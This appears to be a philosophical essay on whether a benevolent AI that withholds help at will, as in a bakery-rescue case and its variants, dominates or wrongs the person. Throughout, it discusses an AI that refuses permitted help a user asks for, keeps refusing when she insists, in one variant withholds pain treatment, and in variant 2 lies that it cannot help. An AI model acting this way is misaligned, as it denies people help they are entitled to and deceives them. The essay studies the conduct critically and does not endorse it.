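# Whether an accurate, benevolent AI that can withhold help at will still dominates people

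## The case and the terms needed to judge it

Domination, in political philosophy, is the condition of being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not that agent ever uses the power. The Romans called it *dominatio*, the relation of a master to a slave. Republican theorists of freedom, the best known of whom is the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit, hold that a person is free only if nobody has this power over her. ("Republican" here refers to the Roman republic, not a modern party.) Their theory has entered debates about artificial intelligence because it offers a reason to object to a powerful AI even when the AI means well and makes no mistakes. That objection is hard to assess when the AI does nothing to a person except decline to help her, and is right about what she would want. The questions are whether such an AI dominates her and whether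 it wrongs her.

### The bakery and its variants

Ines owns a bakery that is losing money, and her savings will last about four more months. She describes the business to an AI and asks for a plan that would save it. The AI has such a plan but, acting only out of goodwill, declines to share it because it correctly predicts that Ines, if she had full information and reasoned soundly, would want her actual self to work the problem out alone. Full information includes the chance that she fails and the bakery closes, so the prediction already takes that chance into account.

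The AI in this case withholds help at will, meaning that it declines to give help it could give and that only its own judgment decides whether it helps. Six variants of the case show which details make this look more or less objectionable.

1. The AI refuses openly and tells Ines why. Nobody else within her reach could produce a workable plan.
2. The AI tells her, falsely, that it cannot help.
3. The AI declines at first but hands over the plan if she insists.
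4. Ines asked the AI in advance to refuse her if she ever came to it for this kind of help.
5. Other helpers, as able as the AI, would give her a plan if she went to them.
6. Ines is in severe pain, and what the AI withholds is treatment. Its prediction is again correct: her fully informed self would want her to go without.

Variant 1 is the plain case, and each of the others changes only one feature of it. The AI in variant 3 is therefore still the only one able to help Ines, and the AI in variant 5 still refuses openly. Variants 3 and 4 give her some say over the refusal, afterwards in 3 and beforehand in 4. Variant 5 lowers her dependence on the AI, meaning how much she loses if one helper refuses, given the other help she could get. Variant 6 raises the stakes, and someone untroubled by the bakery case may be troubled by the pain case, although the AI reasons the same way in both.

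### Worse off, dominated, wronged

Ines could complain that the refusal leaves her worse off, that the AI dominates her, or that the AI wrongs her. These complaints are easy to confuse, but none of them implies another. Here, wronging her means violating a claim that she in particular holds, the way a person holds a claim against someone who made her a promise.

Suppose a better bakery opens across the street from Ines's and takes half her customers. She is worse off, but the new bakery has no power over her choices and has not violated any claim she has. Hamilton (2025) gives a smaller example in *Digital Domination*. A Metro passenger takes a seat without knowing that a woman who boards several stops later regards it as her favourite. He upsets her plans but does her no injustice.

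A person can also be dominated without losing anything by it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes an employee whose employer could fire her for speaking for or against the government. At election time he lets her say what she likes. She does so and keeps her job, but she spoke only with his permission. It is less clear whether he has wronged her. If he never sought the power, the law gives it to every employer, and he campaigns to change the law, it would be odd to say that he has violated a claim of hers. Her complaint seems to be against the law, though she is still subject to his will.

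Now take a friend who promises to run Ines's market stall on Saturday and does not bother to turn up. Rain keeps every customer at home, so the stall would have earned nothing. Ines is no worse off and the friend has no power over her, but the friend has wronged her, and she can call the friend to account for it. (Accountability of this kind, between one person and another, is central to the moral theory of the philosopher Stephen Darwall.)

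"Worse off" also needs a baseline. Without the plan, Ines has less money than she would have with it, at least for the next year or so, but she is no worse off than if the AI did not exist. Whether a refusal interferes with her at all depends heavily on which baseline we use.

### Two views of freedom

Isaiah Berlin, quoted by Hamilton, described one kind of freedom as being able to "act unobstructed by others". On this view, freedom as non-interference, a person is free to the extent that nobody gets in her way. Republicans test the view with the case of a slave whose master is kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the master has a protected right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, and could start whipping them for no reason, but he mostly leaves them alone. Since he rarely interferes, the non-interference view seems to imply that the slaves have a good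 measure of freedom, which many people find very hard to accept.

Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, discusses this as the "lucky slave" argument. Slavery is a paradigm of unfreedom, so a theory that cannot explain why a slave is unfree has failed. The argument also assumes that a slave with a kind enough master escapes interference, which is the weaker step. A defender of non-interference can reply that a slave who tried to leave for good would soon face plenty of interference. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have both defended non-interference against the republicans, so the slave case has not ended the dispute.

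The republican alternative is freedom as non-domination. It counts the slave as unfree because the master could interfere whenever he chose, and the slave does as he likes only by permission. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, extends the case to a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain, and concludes that people living under it would resemble the pets of kind owners. Sparrow's AI could overpower anyone who tried to limit it. The AI in the bakery case has much less power and, in variant 1, only refuses, so extending his conclusion to Ines requires further argument.

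### What domination and interference are

Sparrow uses the definition in Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997), on which one agent dominates another to the extent that it has "the capacity to interfere", can do so "on an arbitrary basis", and has this capacity "in certain choices that the other is in a position to make". An act has an arbitrary basis if it depends only on the agent's own decision or judgment, so that nothing forces the agent to track the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves judge those interests. A power tracks a person's interests or wishes when its use changes as they change. The AI's refusals do track what Ines would want with full information, but nothing outside the AI forces them to. It also matters that the definition refers to interests as people themselves judge them, because when Ines asks for the plan, she judges hers differently than she would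 with full information.

In *Freedom as Antipower*, published a year before the book, Pettit (1996) put the middle condition another way, saying that the dominating agent can interfere "with impunity and at will". This wording separates two things that "arbitrary" combines. An agent interferes at will if its own choice settles the matter, and with impunity if it faces no penalty afterwards. A landlord who may evict a tenant on a whim, and must then pay her a year's rent, can interfere at will but not with impunity. The AI in variant 1 needs no one's permission to refuse and faces no penalty for refusing. In variant 3 it gives way when Ines insists, so its own choice no longer seems to settle the matter.

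The word "arbitrary" has caused trouble because in ordinary speech an arbitrary decision is a bad one. Pettit (2026) therefore distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which nothing outside the holder's will reliably checks, from a power of arbitrary interference, which would be a power to interfere in some objectionable way. Domination is the first kind of power, however the holder uses it. Pettit holds that people who miss the distinction wrongly suppose that the republican definition of freedom includes a value judgment. Whether the AI has arbitrary power over Ines depends on what could stop or overrule it, not on whether its refusals are good.

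Some theorists sympathetic to the republican idea think that a bare capacity to interfere is not enough for domination. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* uses the case of a mugger to argue that the capacity view is ambiguous, and that depending on how it is read, it is either far too broad to capture domination as a social reality or reduces to a view based on interference. Pettit accepts that the mugger dominates, because a chance opportunity gives him power. This dispute matters for Ines because her dealings with the AI may amount to a single conversation. Anyone who thinks domination requires a lasting relation backed by social arrangements will be less likely to find it in her case.

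In Pettit's account, a person has a choice among options when she can bring about each one or not, as she wishes. Another agent interferes in that choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one, misrepresents it to her, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. Removal may involve force or control of the agenda. Replacement typically attaches a penalty, so that speaking out becomes speaking out and losing one's job. Misrepresentation covers deceit and the manipulation of someone's understanding. Carter and Kramer, by contrast, count only the removal of an option, while Philippe Van Parijs holds that no agent need interfere knowingly.

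Pettit also counts two ways of doing the same thing as one option if the difference does not matter to the person, such as writing to a newspaper by letter or by email. By that rule, a plan from the AI and an equally good plan from a consultant may well be one option for Ines in variant 5. The lie in variant 2 looks like a clear misrepresentation. It is harder to say whether an honest refusal removes or replaces an option.

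Interference does not always dominate or wrong the person interfered with. Hamilton borrows Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may thank a friend for locking up the drink. On Hamilton's account, the lock improves the alcoholic's condition by protecting her ability to choose sobriety. A republican cannot accept this as the whole explanation, because a master might improve his slave's condition too. Variant 4 puts Ines in a position similar to the alcoholic's, except that she asked for the interference.

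The holder of this kind of power must know that it has the means to interfere, since Pettit thinks an agent ignorant of its own resources is strictly unable to do so. The AI meets this condition in every variant, because it decides to withhold something it has identified as available. The person subject to the power doesn't need to know about it. If she learns of it years later, she was still unfree at the time, even though she felt nothing. In variant 2, Ines has no idea of the AI's power, and on Pettit's view her ignorance would not make her any freer.

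### Basic liberties, and the dominated person

Pettit allows that dominating a choice may always be bad to some extent, but he reserves the serious complaint for dominating a person. He uses the basic liberties to distinguish the two. These are the choices that are intuitively important for flourishing in a given society, and his present-day examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house, gaining access to material resources and entering contracts. The list changes with technology and culture. Everyone must also be able to exercise these liberties at the same time, so the law has to specify them so that one person's enjoyment is consistent with everyone else's.

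Someone who faces an unchecked power in some minor matter has a dominated choice. She is a dominated person if she lacks adequate security, equal to that of other citizens, in her basic liberties. Pettit's measure of adequacy is the "eyeball test": people should be able to look one another in the eye without having good reason, based on the other's power of interference, for fear or deference. People can pass the test without being completely insulated from each other. Trivial penalties may not matter, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the rich. Sparrow treats the test as showing whether people feel dominated, and infers that those who do probably are. In Pettit's recent account, the test is whether people have good reason for fear or deference. This seems the better reading, because whether people feel dominated can depend on how timid or brave they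 are, as well as on whether someone has power over them.

If the AI refused to recommend a film, Ines would have a dominated choice at most, and hardly anyone would mind. Its refusal to give her a plan that would save her bakery arguably touches a basic liberty, because running her own business is part of managing her own affairs and the plan affects her access to material resources. But that liberty might protect only her freedom to run the bakery as she sees fit, which the AI leaves alone, and not entitle her to anyone's advice. Variant 6 is a stronger candidate, because severe pain gets in the way of almost everything else a person might choose to do.

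### Idealized wishes, and what the case assumes

A person's idealized wishes are what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed and reasoning well. The words "for her actual self" are needed because a fully informed Ines would already know the plan and have nothing left to work out, so what counts is what she would want for the Ines who does not know it. The notion comes from informed-desire theories of well-being. Shemmer (2011) recounts in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that these theories arose to repair the simple view that whatever a person desires is good for her, which fails when someone desires a drug without knowing its effects. Peter Railton's influential 1986 version identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances".

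The closest idea in writing on AI safety comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes humankind would share "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Its simplest example involves only Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond, or let him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully in future. The AI that refuses Ines does something close to the last of these.

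If Railton's account is right and the prediction is correct, the refusal is good for Ines, even if the bakery closes. Shemmer argues that accounts of this type do not match ordinary intuitions about well-being, so this conclusion is open to dispute. Whether the AI dominates Ines and whether it wrongs her are separate questions.

The case assumes that the AI is accurate without defending this, and the assumption is a large one. Connie Rosati and David Sobel have both argued that the idea of full information is incoherent, because a fully informed person would have to know how events feel from within every possible life, and some of those points of view exclude one another. Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against the theory as usually stated. Yudkowsky himself warns people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because human guesses are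 too unreliable and the human urge to meddle in other lives "for their own good" is too strong. These seem good reasons to distrust any actual system said to know Ines's idealized wishes. The case sets them aside by stipulation, so any complaint she still has must rest on something other than error or ill will.

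## Whether refusing to help counts as interference

The AI can dominate Ines only if it has the power to interfere in her choices, and refusing to help her may not count as interference. Pettit's list of interferences does not include leaving a person as she was. Ines has a failing bakery and about four months of savings both before she asks for the plan and after the AI refuses.

### The objection in steps

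The argument that the AI does not dominate her runs as follows.

1. An agent dominates a person only if it has the power to interfere in her choices at will.
2. An agent that declines to help a person does not interfere in her choices.
3. So the power to decline at will is not a power to interfere at will.
4. So the AI does not dominate Ines by having the power to decline.

The opening premise is the republican definition of domination, so anyone who accuses the AI of domination in that sense must accept it. The claim to examine is that declining to help is not interference. This claim rests on the ordinary distinction between harming someone and failing to help her, and a person who accepts it can still call the AI callous or say that it wrongs Ines. The conclusion covers only the power to decline. If the AI could empty Ines's bank account, it would have a power to interfere, whether or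 not refusing to help counts as interference.

Pettit's requirement that a person's options be up to her gives the claim some support. A rescue on the AI's plan requires the AI's cooperation, so perhaps it was never one of Ines's options, in which case the AI has not taken an option from her. In the 2026 draft, Pettit also mentions people who defer to someone because they want that person's affection or patronage. He sets them aside because their reason to defer, even if it is a good one, does not come from a power of interference. If Ines flattered the AI in the hope of getting a plan, she would look much like someone seeking patronage.

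The argument that Ines is held back by her own ignorance seems weak. It relies on Pettit's assumption, in a chapter for a handbook of republicanism, that only an external or environmental hindrance reduces the freedom of a choice, and not knowing how to save a bakery sounds internal. But *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), which sets out a formal model of when AI systems really assist people, treats information as a resource alongside money and housing. If a librarian locks the door, the readers outside do not know what is in the books, but the lock is still external to them.

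The claim that refusing to help is not interference gets better support from how common refusals are. Banks turn down loans, galleries turn down paintings, and plumbers decline to come on Saturdays. If each of these refusals were interference, most people would live under the power of most businesses, and "domination" would no longer describe anything like the condition of a slave. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that Pettit's major studies say almost nothing about markets, and that markets are a major problem for republican views of freedom. Counting every refusal to deal as interference would make that problem much worse for republicans.

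However, the argument about options would also exclude one of Pettit's own examples of a dominated choice, that of an employee who can speak her mind at election time only because her employer allows it. She can't speak out and keep her job just by wishing to, because the employer has to go on employing her. Firing her consists largely in ceasing to pay her wages, so republican theory already treats at least one power to stop providing something as a power to interfere. Her case differs from Ines's because she already has the job, and because the employer would use its loss to penalise a particular thing she might do. The AI refuses outright, without penalising anything or asking for anything in return.

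But an AI that can refuse outright can also refuse conditionally. It could tell Ines that she will get the plan only if she sacks her brother. A goodwilled AI would never do this, but domination depends on what an agent can do. So even if an outright refusal isn't interference, the power to refuse is still a power to interfere if the AI could use it to set such terms and if setting them would be interference.

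### The pharmacist, the spring, the beach and the border

In *Liberdade como antipoder* (2010), the Portuguese translation of his 1996 essay *Freedom as Antipower*, Pettit argues that omissions can count as interference. He defines interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choice situation by changing her options, the outcomes she expects from them, or their actual outcomes. Because the context sets the baseline for judging whether her situation is worse, an omission can worsen it. For example, he thinks we should almost certainly say that a pharmacist interferes if he refuses, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that a customer urgently needs. He says the same of a judge who, out of spite, refuses to make available a more lenient sentence that the law allows. A pharmacist who will sell only at an extortionate price also interferes.

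The essay also lists being the only doctor or police officer in the area as a source of power over other people, who may need that person's help and goodwill in an emergency. This describes the AI in variant 1 fairly well, since nobody else within Ines's reach could produce a workable plan.

The words "for no good reason" make the comparison with Ines awkward. The AI has a reason, and by assumption it is correct about what she would want with full information. A pharmacist who withholds a drug because it would react badly with another one the customer takes also has a good reason. If only unreasonable refusals count as interference, neither the AI nor this pharmacist interferes. But Pettit insists in the same essay that interference need not be immoral. He counts someone who deliberately occupies the only telephone box so that you cannot make a call, even if that person is within his rights,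 and a trader who deliberately cuts his prices to take your customers. If these count, a justified refusal should count too, and the lack of a good reason probably just makes Pettit's pharmacist a clearer example.

The AI also meets the essay's condition of intention, because it intends Ines to go without the plan. It does not intend to harm her, but the definition concerns her choice situation, not her welfare, so a kind purpose does not stop the refusal from counting as interference.

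It is less clear why the pharmacist's customer counts as worse off, since she arrives and leaves without the medicine. It must be because pharmacies ordinarily sell people the drugs they need at the usual price. Suppose instead that the only person with the drug were a fellow train passenger who refused to part with it. We might think her mean, but few of us would say that she interfered with anyone. The drug, the need and the refusal are the same in both cases, but the customer could count on the pharmacist, and not the passenger, to provide the drug.

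The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek drew a similar line in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He argues that a famous painter who will paint someone's portrait only for a very high fee does not coerce that person. He makes an exception for the owner of a spring in an oasis where people settled on the assumption that they could always get water at a reasonable price. If they later must do whatever the owner demands or die of thirst, perhaps because another spring has dried up, Hayek calls this coercion, even though the owner did nothing to cause the shortage.

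Hayek thinks of coercion as making someone serve another person's ends instead of her own plans, so an owner who shut the gate and demanded nothing might not coerce the settlers, even though they would fare worse. The AI resembles this owner, so Hayek's concept does not quite apply to it. Whether the owner demands anything matters less on the republican account, because an owner who can shut the gate can also set terms for opening it, and the settlers are subject to that power before he uses it.

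Two remarks in the 2026 draft suggest opposite answers. One concerns lifeguards whom a local council hires to watch a beach at weekends. Pettit says that they would dominate the beachgoers if nothing limited their power to rule people unfit to enter the water, "or at least to swim on their watch". If he means that the lifeguards could order people out of the water while on duty, they would be removing an option, and the example has no bearing on withholding help. But "at least" suggests a weaker power, to decide whom they will watch. A swimmer they decline to watch can still go in, but without their protection. According to the draft, an agent can replace an option by raising the probability of a consequence that matters to the chooser, and swimming unwatched carries a greater risk of drowning. On this reading, lifeguards interfere when they withhold their service. But the remark is made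 in passing, and the first reading may be more natural, so it is weak evidence either way.

The other remark, in a footnote, favours the objection. Pettit asks whether a state dominates foreigners by refusing them entry. He answers that it does not in the straightforward sense, which involves the kind of interference that goes with imposing law. He allows that republicans may still have grounds to demand that capable states admit certain migrants. A refusal may therefore ruin a life, and may breach a duty to admit, without straightforwardly interfering. A state also keeps people out with fences and guards, while the AI uses no force, so it is harder to say that the AI interferes if the state does not. However, the footnote leaves other kinds of interference open, and most people whom a state turns away had no particular reason to expect admission. A traveller with a valid visa whom officials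 send home from the airport seems much closer to the pharmacist's customer.

The employer, the pharmacist and the owner of the spring would each interfere by not providing something, so the distinction between acting and omitting cannot settle whether a refusal is interference. A refusal can remove an option from a person only if she already had it. Whether we count her as having had it depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the refusal with to judge whether it makes her worse off or merely fails to make her better off.

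### Worse off than what?

The philosopher Robert Nozick faced this problem in his essay *Coercion* (1969) when he tried to distinguish threats from offers. Roughly, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. But "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Suppose an owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what would otherwise happen, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat the slave.

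Nozick's other example works the opposite way. A dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict announces that he will now sell only if the addict beats somebody up. The addict has no moral claim to the drugs, but he could count on buying them, so the announcement looks like a threat. Nozick tentatively suggests that when the expected course of events differs from the morally required one, we should judge the proposal against whichever the recipient would prefer. By that test, an AI that offered Ines the plan on condition that she sacked her brother would be threatening her if she could otherwise have counted on the plan or had a right to it. If neither were true, it would be making her an offer, though an ugly one.

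Nozick's essay is about proposals, and the AI in variant 1 makes none. But the same three comparisons can be made for an outright refusal, and they lead to different answers.

If we compare what Ines has after a refusal with what she had before it, the AI never interferes by refusing. In variants 1 and 5 she has the same failing bakery before and after, and in variant 6 she has the same pain. This comparison has the advantage of requiring no view about what people owe one another. It also gives the right answer about the employee, who had her wages, and about the settlers, who had water. It would count an AI as interfering if it had run Ines's ordering and accounts for two years and then stopped. But it implies that the pharmacist does not interfere, because his customer had no medicine when she walked in, and Pettit thinks it almost certain that he does.

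Nozick defends a related comparison in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A medical researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms does not make anyone worse off than if he had not invented it, whereas someone who takes over the only water hole in a desert does make others worse off. If the AI in variant 6 worked out a treatment that nobody else would have found, it is in the same position as the researcher, and on this comparison its refusal takes nothing from Ines.

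**What she could normally expect.** Variant 1 doesn't specify whether the AI ordinarily gives business plans to people who ask. If it does, Ines could count on getting one, and the refusal puts her below the baseline. If it has never done so, the refusal doesn't. In variant 5 she could expect a good plan from somebody, and she can still get one. In variant 6 the refusal puts her well below the baseline if she lives where people in severe pain ordinarily receive treatment.

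This comparison fits the pharmacist case, and it seems the closest to what Pettit means by letting the context fix the point of measurement. Its weakness is that a powerful agent can lower the baseline by behaving badly for long enough. A slave whose owner beats him daily expects to be beaten. If an AI kept refusing everyone, people would stop expecting its help, so its first refusal would count as interference but its thousandth might not, even though Ines would be in the same position both times.

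**What she is entitled to.** Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher who has criticised the republican theory, says that interference means either invading someone's body or property or "leaving someone's choice situation worse than they are entitled to". Pettit replies that this is not very different from his own view. By this standard, the refusals in variants 1 and 5 are probably not interference, because Ines does not seem entitled to a business plan unless she has paid for one or a law requires the AI to advise her. The case for interference is stronger in variant 6. London and Heidari hold that each person has a claim to function above some threshold in the distinct spheres of life, and severe pain could easily push someone below it. But that claim may be against a health service or the state rather than whichever agent happens to have the treatment.

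This baseline creates a problem for republicans who want to keep value judgments out of the definition of domination. If we must decide that Ines is entitled to the plan before we can say that the AI interferes, we cannot then cite domination to explain why she should have it. A republican could avoid this circularity by counting only entitlements that law or settled custom already gives her, since whether these exist is a matter of fact. But then, wherever neither law nor custom gives people a claim to an AI's help, refusing to help would not count as interference on this ground.

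None of the three seems right alone. The most defensible position is probably close to Nozick's suggestion. On this view, a refusal puts a person below the baseline if it denies her something she could normally count on, or something law or custom already entitles her to. This covers the pharmacist and the slave but not the passenger on the train. Variant 1 then depends on how the AI ordinarily behaves.

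### How much a refusal costs

A refusal can leave someone below a baseline and still hardly matter. If the corner shop will not sell Ines flour but the next shop will, she loses a few minutes. The political theorist Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), makes dependence a condition of domination, along with an imbalance of power and the arbitrariness of that power. For Lovett, the more a person would lose by leaving a relationship, the more she depends on it. A tenant who could move next door tomorrow at the same rent hardly depends on her landlord. What a person believes she would lose also counts, since someone who wrongly thinks she cannot leave will put up with much the same treatment as someone who really cannot.

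As an illustration, suppose Ines's prospects over the next few years, scored out of 100, are 100 with the AI's help, 90 with the next helper's and 20 with none. Her dependence on the AI is the difference between her prospects with its help and her prospects with the best substitute she can get. The AI's refusal lowers her score by 10 if other helpers exist and by 80 if none do. The AI has the same plan and the same reason for refusing in both cases, so how much power its refusal gives it depends on what other help she can get.

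The other helpers in variant 5 are as able as the AI, so the 10 points Ines loses need not come from a worse plan. She has to find one of them and describe her business again, which takes time. If this took two of her four remaining months, the 90 might fall to 60, and the refusal would leave her 40 points worse off. If she did not know that other helpers existed, she would act as though the refusal left her 80 points worse off, and on Lovett's account the AI would have nearly as much hold over her as in variant 1. Variant 5 also stipulates that the other helpers are willing, which matters because an equally accurate and well-meaning helper might refuse her for the same reason the AI did.

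Lovett measures how much the weaker party would lose by leaving, whereas here the AI is the one that refuses. The loss is the same size, and his reason for caring about it still applies. Someone who would lose too much by leaving has to put up with whatever answer she gets. Ines is in that position in variant 1 but not in variant 5.

Considering how much people depend on a provider also resolves much of the worry about markets. A plumber who won't come on a Saturday has little power over anyone in a town with thirty plumbers. A bank that is the only lender to small businesses may have power over them, but republicans can accept that conclusion without much difficulty.

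Depending on someone's help is not enough to make their refusal interference. A patient with a very rare blood type may die if one particular stranger declines to donate. He depends on that stranger completely, but most people would not say she interferes with him by declining, because he had no claim on her blood and no reason to count on it.

### The lie in variant 2

If the AI falsely tells Ines that it cannot help, it interferes with her whether or not it gives her less help than some baseline. Pettit counts deceit as interference because it misrepresents an option.

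The AI's lie changes how Ines sees the options she has, which are to keep trading, close now while she still has some savings, or look for help further away. Getting the plan from the AI may not have been one of them, since the AI was never going to hand it over. But if she believes that a very capable AI found nothing to suggest, she will probably think her bakery cannot be saved, and she may close it sooner than she would have if she had known that a workable plan existed. In variant 1 the AI tells her why it is refusing, so she knows that the business can survive.

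If we accept Pettit's list, Variant 2 therefore involves interference on every baseline. Carter and Kramer count only the removal of an option as interference. They could disagree, because Ines can still do everything she could do before. They would presumably say that the AI has wronged her in some other way.

A refusal without an explanation falls between the variants. If the AI said only that it would rather not advise her, Ines might well draw the same conclusion as she would have from the lie. Whether that counts as misrepresentation depends on whether the AI foresees the mistake and lets her make it. An AI that can predict her idealized wishes would probably foresee it.

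### If everyone relied on AI

Ines is no worse off in variant 1 than if the AI did not exist. This holds for one baker in one conversation, but may not if most people come to rely on AI for this kind of help.

Suppose that before anyone used AI, a consultant in Ines's town would have brought her prospects to 90. Ten years later, nearly every business takes its advice from AI, and the consultants have found other work. If the AI now refuses to help Ines, her prospects are only 20. Her dependence has risen from 10 to 80 without any change in what the AI does. She is also worse off than if the AI had never existed, because she would then still have had the consultant. The refusal therefore leaves her below even the baseline Nozick uses for the medical researcher. Her prospects might be lower than 20 if people had also stopped learning to run a business unaided.

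People can lose the means to exercise their basic liberties without anyone intending it. Pettit notes that a new technology can cause this by making hard-earned skills redundant. He holds that the state should make up the loss, partly so that others cannot exploit people's need by getting them to accept contracts under which they are likely to be dominated.

Hayek's oasis suggests that the baseline moves when people arrange their lives around an assumption, as the settlers did when they moved to the desert expecting water. London and Heidari imply that it moves earlier. In their model, a person's freedom is the set of ways of living she could achieve by choosing among the resources accessible to her and the ways of using them. A resource is accessible if she can convert what she already has into it, for example by buying it, so an AI system counts as soon as it is on sale, even if no one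 relies on it yet.

If we extend their definition to the plan itself, the plan is accessible to Ines in variant 3, where she can get it by insisting, but not in variant 1, where nothing she owns or does will get it. We can therefore use the model to show that she has less freedom without the plan than with it, but we cannot tell from the definition alone whether the AI reduced her freedom or merely declined to increase it.

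Reliance does not always create an expectation worth protecting. If a neighbour who has lent me his ladder every spring stops doing so, I may be annoyed, but he has not interfered with me. The settlers seem different because they gave up other places to live and could reasonably assume that the water would stay available. An AI might also make clear from the start that it refuses to help people who would, with full information, want to struggle alone. A baker who relied on it would then have no right to expect help in those cases, so a refusal would not disappoint any legitimate expectation. This reply is weaker once the other helpers have gone, because she then has to accept whatever terms the AI sets. The law has often responded to this sort of reliance by giving people a right to what they had come to expect, as when it required innkeepers and carriers to serve any traveller who could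 pay.

### When a power to withhold is a power to interfere

Deceit aside, a power to withhold help seems to be a power to interfere when all of the following are true.

1. The person would lose a great deal without the help, and she cannot get anything close to it elsewhere at a cost she can bear.
2. She already had the help, could normally count on it, or had a right to it under law or settled custom.
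3. The holder knows that it has the help to give and can withhold it deliberately, and she cannot overrule the refusal.

The corner shop that will not sell Ines flour and the AI in variant 5 both fail the condition about loss. The blood donor fails the condition about what the person could count on. The AI in variant 3 fails the last condition, because Ines can get the plan by insisting, and Pettit does not count something as a hindrance if it is subject to the chooser's own will.

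The AI in variant 6 meets all three if people in Ines's position ordinarily receive treatment or have a right to it. In variant 1 the loss is large, the refusal is deliberate, and Ines cannot overrule it, so the answer depends on whether she could count on the plan. If the AI routinely gives plans to people who ask, it is in a similar position to the pharmacist, and the objection fails. If nobody expects such plans from it yet, the objection holds for now, and Ines's complaint would have to be about something other than domination.

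## Whether goodwill and accuracy end the domination

Suppose Ines could have counted on getting a plan, so the AI's power to refuse her is a power to interfere. The AI dominates her only if this power is also arbitrary, but it always does what she would want if she were fully informed. Unlike a kind master, it will never be in a bad mood. It seems strange to call a power arbitrary if every use of it matches the considered wishes of the person it affects.

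Republican theorists disagree about what kind of check would keep a power from being arbitrary, and the AI comes much closer to meeting some of their standards than others.

### Three accounts of arbitrary power

*What is arbitrary power?* (Arnold and Harris 2017) distinguishes three views, including the tracking account from Pettit's *Republicanism*. On this account, power is arbitrary insofar as nothing forces its holder to track people's interests as those people judge them. A king who happens to serve his subjects' interests still has arbitrary power, because he could stop. A king who is forced to serve their interests only as he judges them also has arbitrary power.

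In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Frank Lovett defends a constraint account, which he presents as a departure from the main view. On this account, power is arbitrary insofar as it is not constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. A licensing clerk who must grant a permit to any baker with a clean kitchen has no arbitrary power over Ines, even if he dislikes her and she had no say in the rule. But a bad rule can also constrain. If a town forbade women to own bakeries and its clerks applied the rule to the letter, the clerks' power would not be arbitrary on this account. A defender can reply that such a rule is unjust for some other reason, but many republicans would find it hard to say that the clerks' power does not threaten the women's freedom.

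The control account is Pettit's later view. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), quoted in Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the interference that matters is interference "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". Arnold and Harris's formulation, which Luck uses, counts one person's power over another as arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures both reliably constrain it and give the other person control over its use. On this account, the clerk's rule would end the domination only if Ines could influence it.

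The control account may be too demanding, since a good court does not let a defendant control her judge. In the 2026 draft, Pettit answers a version of this worry about the state. He argues that citizens can control it together, though none controls it alone, if they share that control equally enough for each to be safe from the state. It is less clear who would share control with Ines over a decision that concerns only her.

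All these accounts count the slave as dominated, so his case does not help us choose between them. Nothing forces his master to track his interests, no rule restrains the master, and the slave has no control over him. To see where the accounts differ, we need a power-holder who is constrained in some of these ways but not others.

### Changing one thing at a time

None of these writers discusses an AI like the one in the bakery case, so the table below applies their accounts to it. It starts from variant 1, in which Ines asks for the plan, her idealized wish is to work alone, and the AI refuses. Each row changes only one thing. The table also includes a second AI, designed so that it can want only to follow people's idealized wishes. I call it the fixed AI, and the original one the goodwilled AI.

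| What changes | The goodwilled AI | The fixed AI | Account the row tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's idealized wish: fully informed, she would now want the plan | Hands over the plan | Hands over the plan | Tracking |
| The AI's own will: it stops caring what she would want | Does whatever it now prefers, and nothing stops it | This change cannot happen | Constraint |
| Ines's stated wish: she now insists on having the plan | Still refuses | Still refuses | Control |

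The AI seems so unobjectionable because, as the row about Ines's idealized wish shows, its conduct depends on something about her, which is not true of most masters. But the tracking account requires something to force the power to track her interests, and the row about the AI's will shows that nothing forces the goodwilled AI to do so. The AI therefore fails even the account it seemed most likely to satisfy. Similarly, the AI by assumption never predicts wrongly, but if it began to, nothing would prevent it from acting on its mistakes.

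Assuming that an AI has goodwill settles how it behaves but leaves open whether anything holds it to that behaviour. Suppose two honest accountants keep equally good books for Ines's bakery, but an auditor checks only one of them. With the other, Ines has only his character to rely on, even if it never fails. Assuming the AI has goodwill is like assuming the unaudited accountant is honest.

The fixed AI does better. Its will cannot change, so there is no change for anyone to prevent. If people know how it works, its design looks like one of the publicly known goals that Lovett accepts as a constraint, and on his account its power would probably not be arbitrary. The tracking account is harder to apply. The design forces the AI to track what Ines would judge to be in her interests if she were fully informed, but when she asks for the plan, she judges that she needs it. The passages of *Republicanism*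 that Sparrow quotes suggest that her actual judgment is the one that counts, even if the informed judgment could also be called hers. Pettit there explains non-arbitrary power by people's ability to contest a decision when they find that it does not answer to their interests, and people contest decisions with the judgment they actually have.

Both AIs fail on the control account. Ines can plead, argue or announce a firm decision, but she gets the same answer as long as her idealized wish is the same. Her words may still affect what the AI does if they tell it something about her. If she insists because she has just learned that the bank will call in her loan, this may change what she would want with full information, and the AI would take account of it. But then her words matter only as evidence, as a cough does to a doctor. If Ines told the AI that she would rather manage alone, it would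 still refuse to give her the plan, so she would get what she asked for, but not because she asked.

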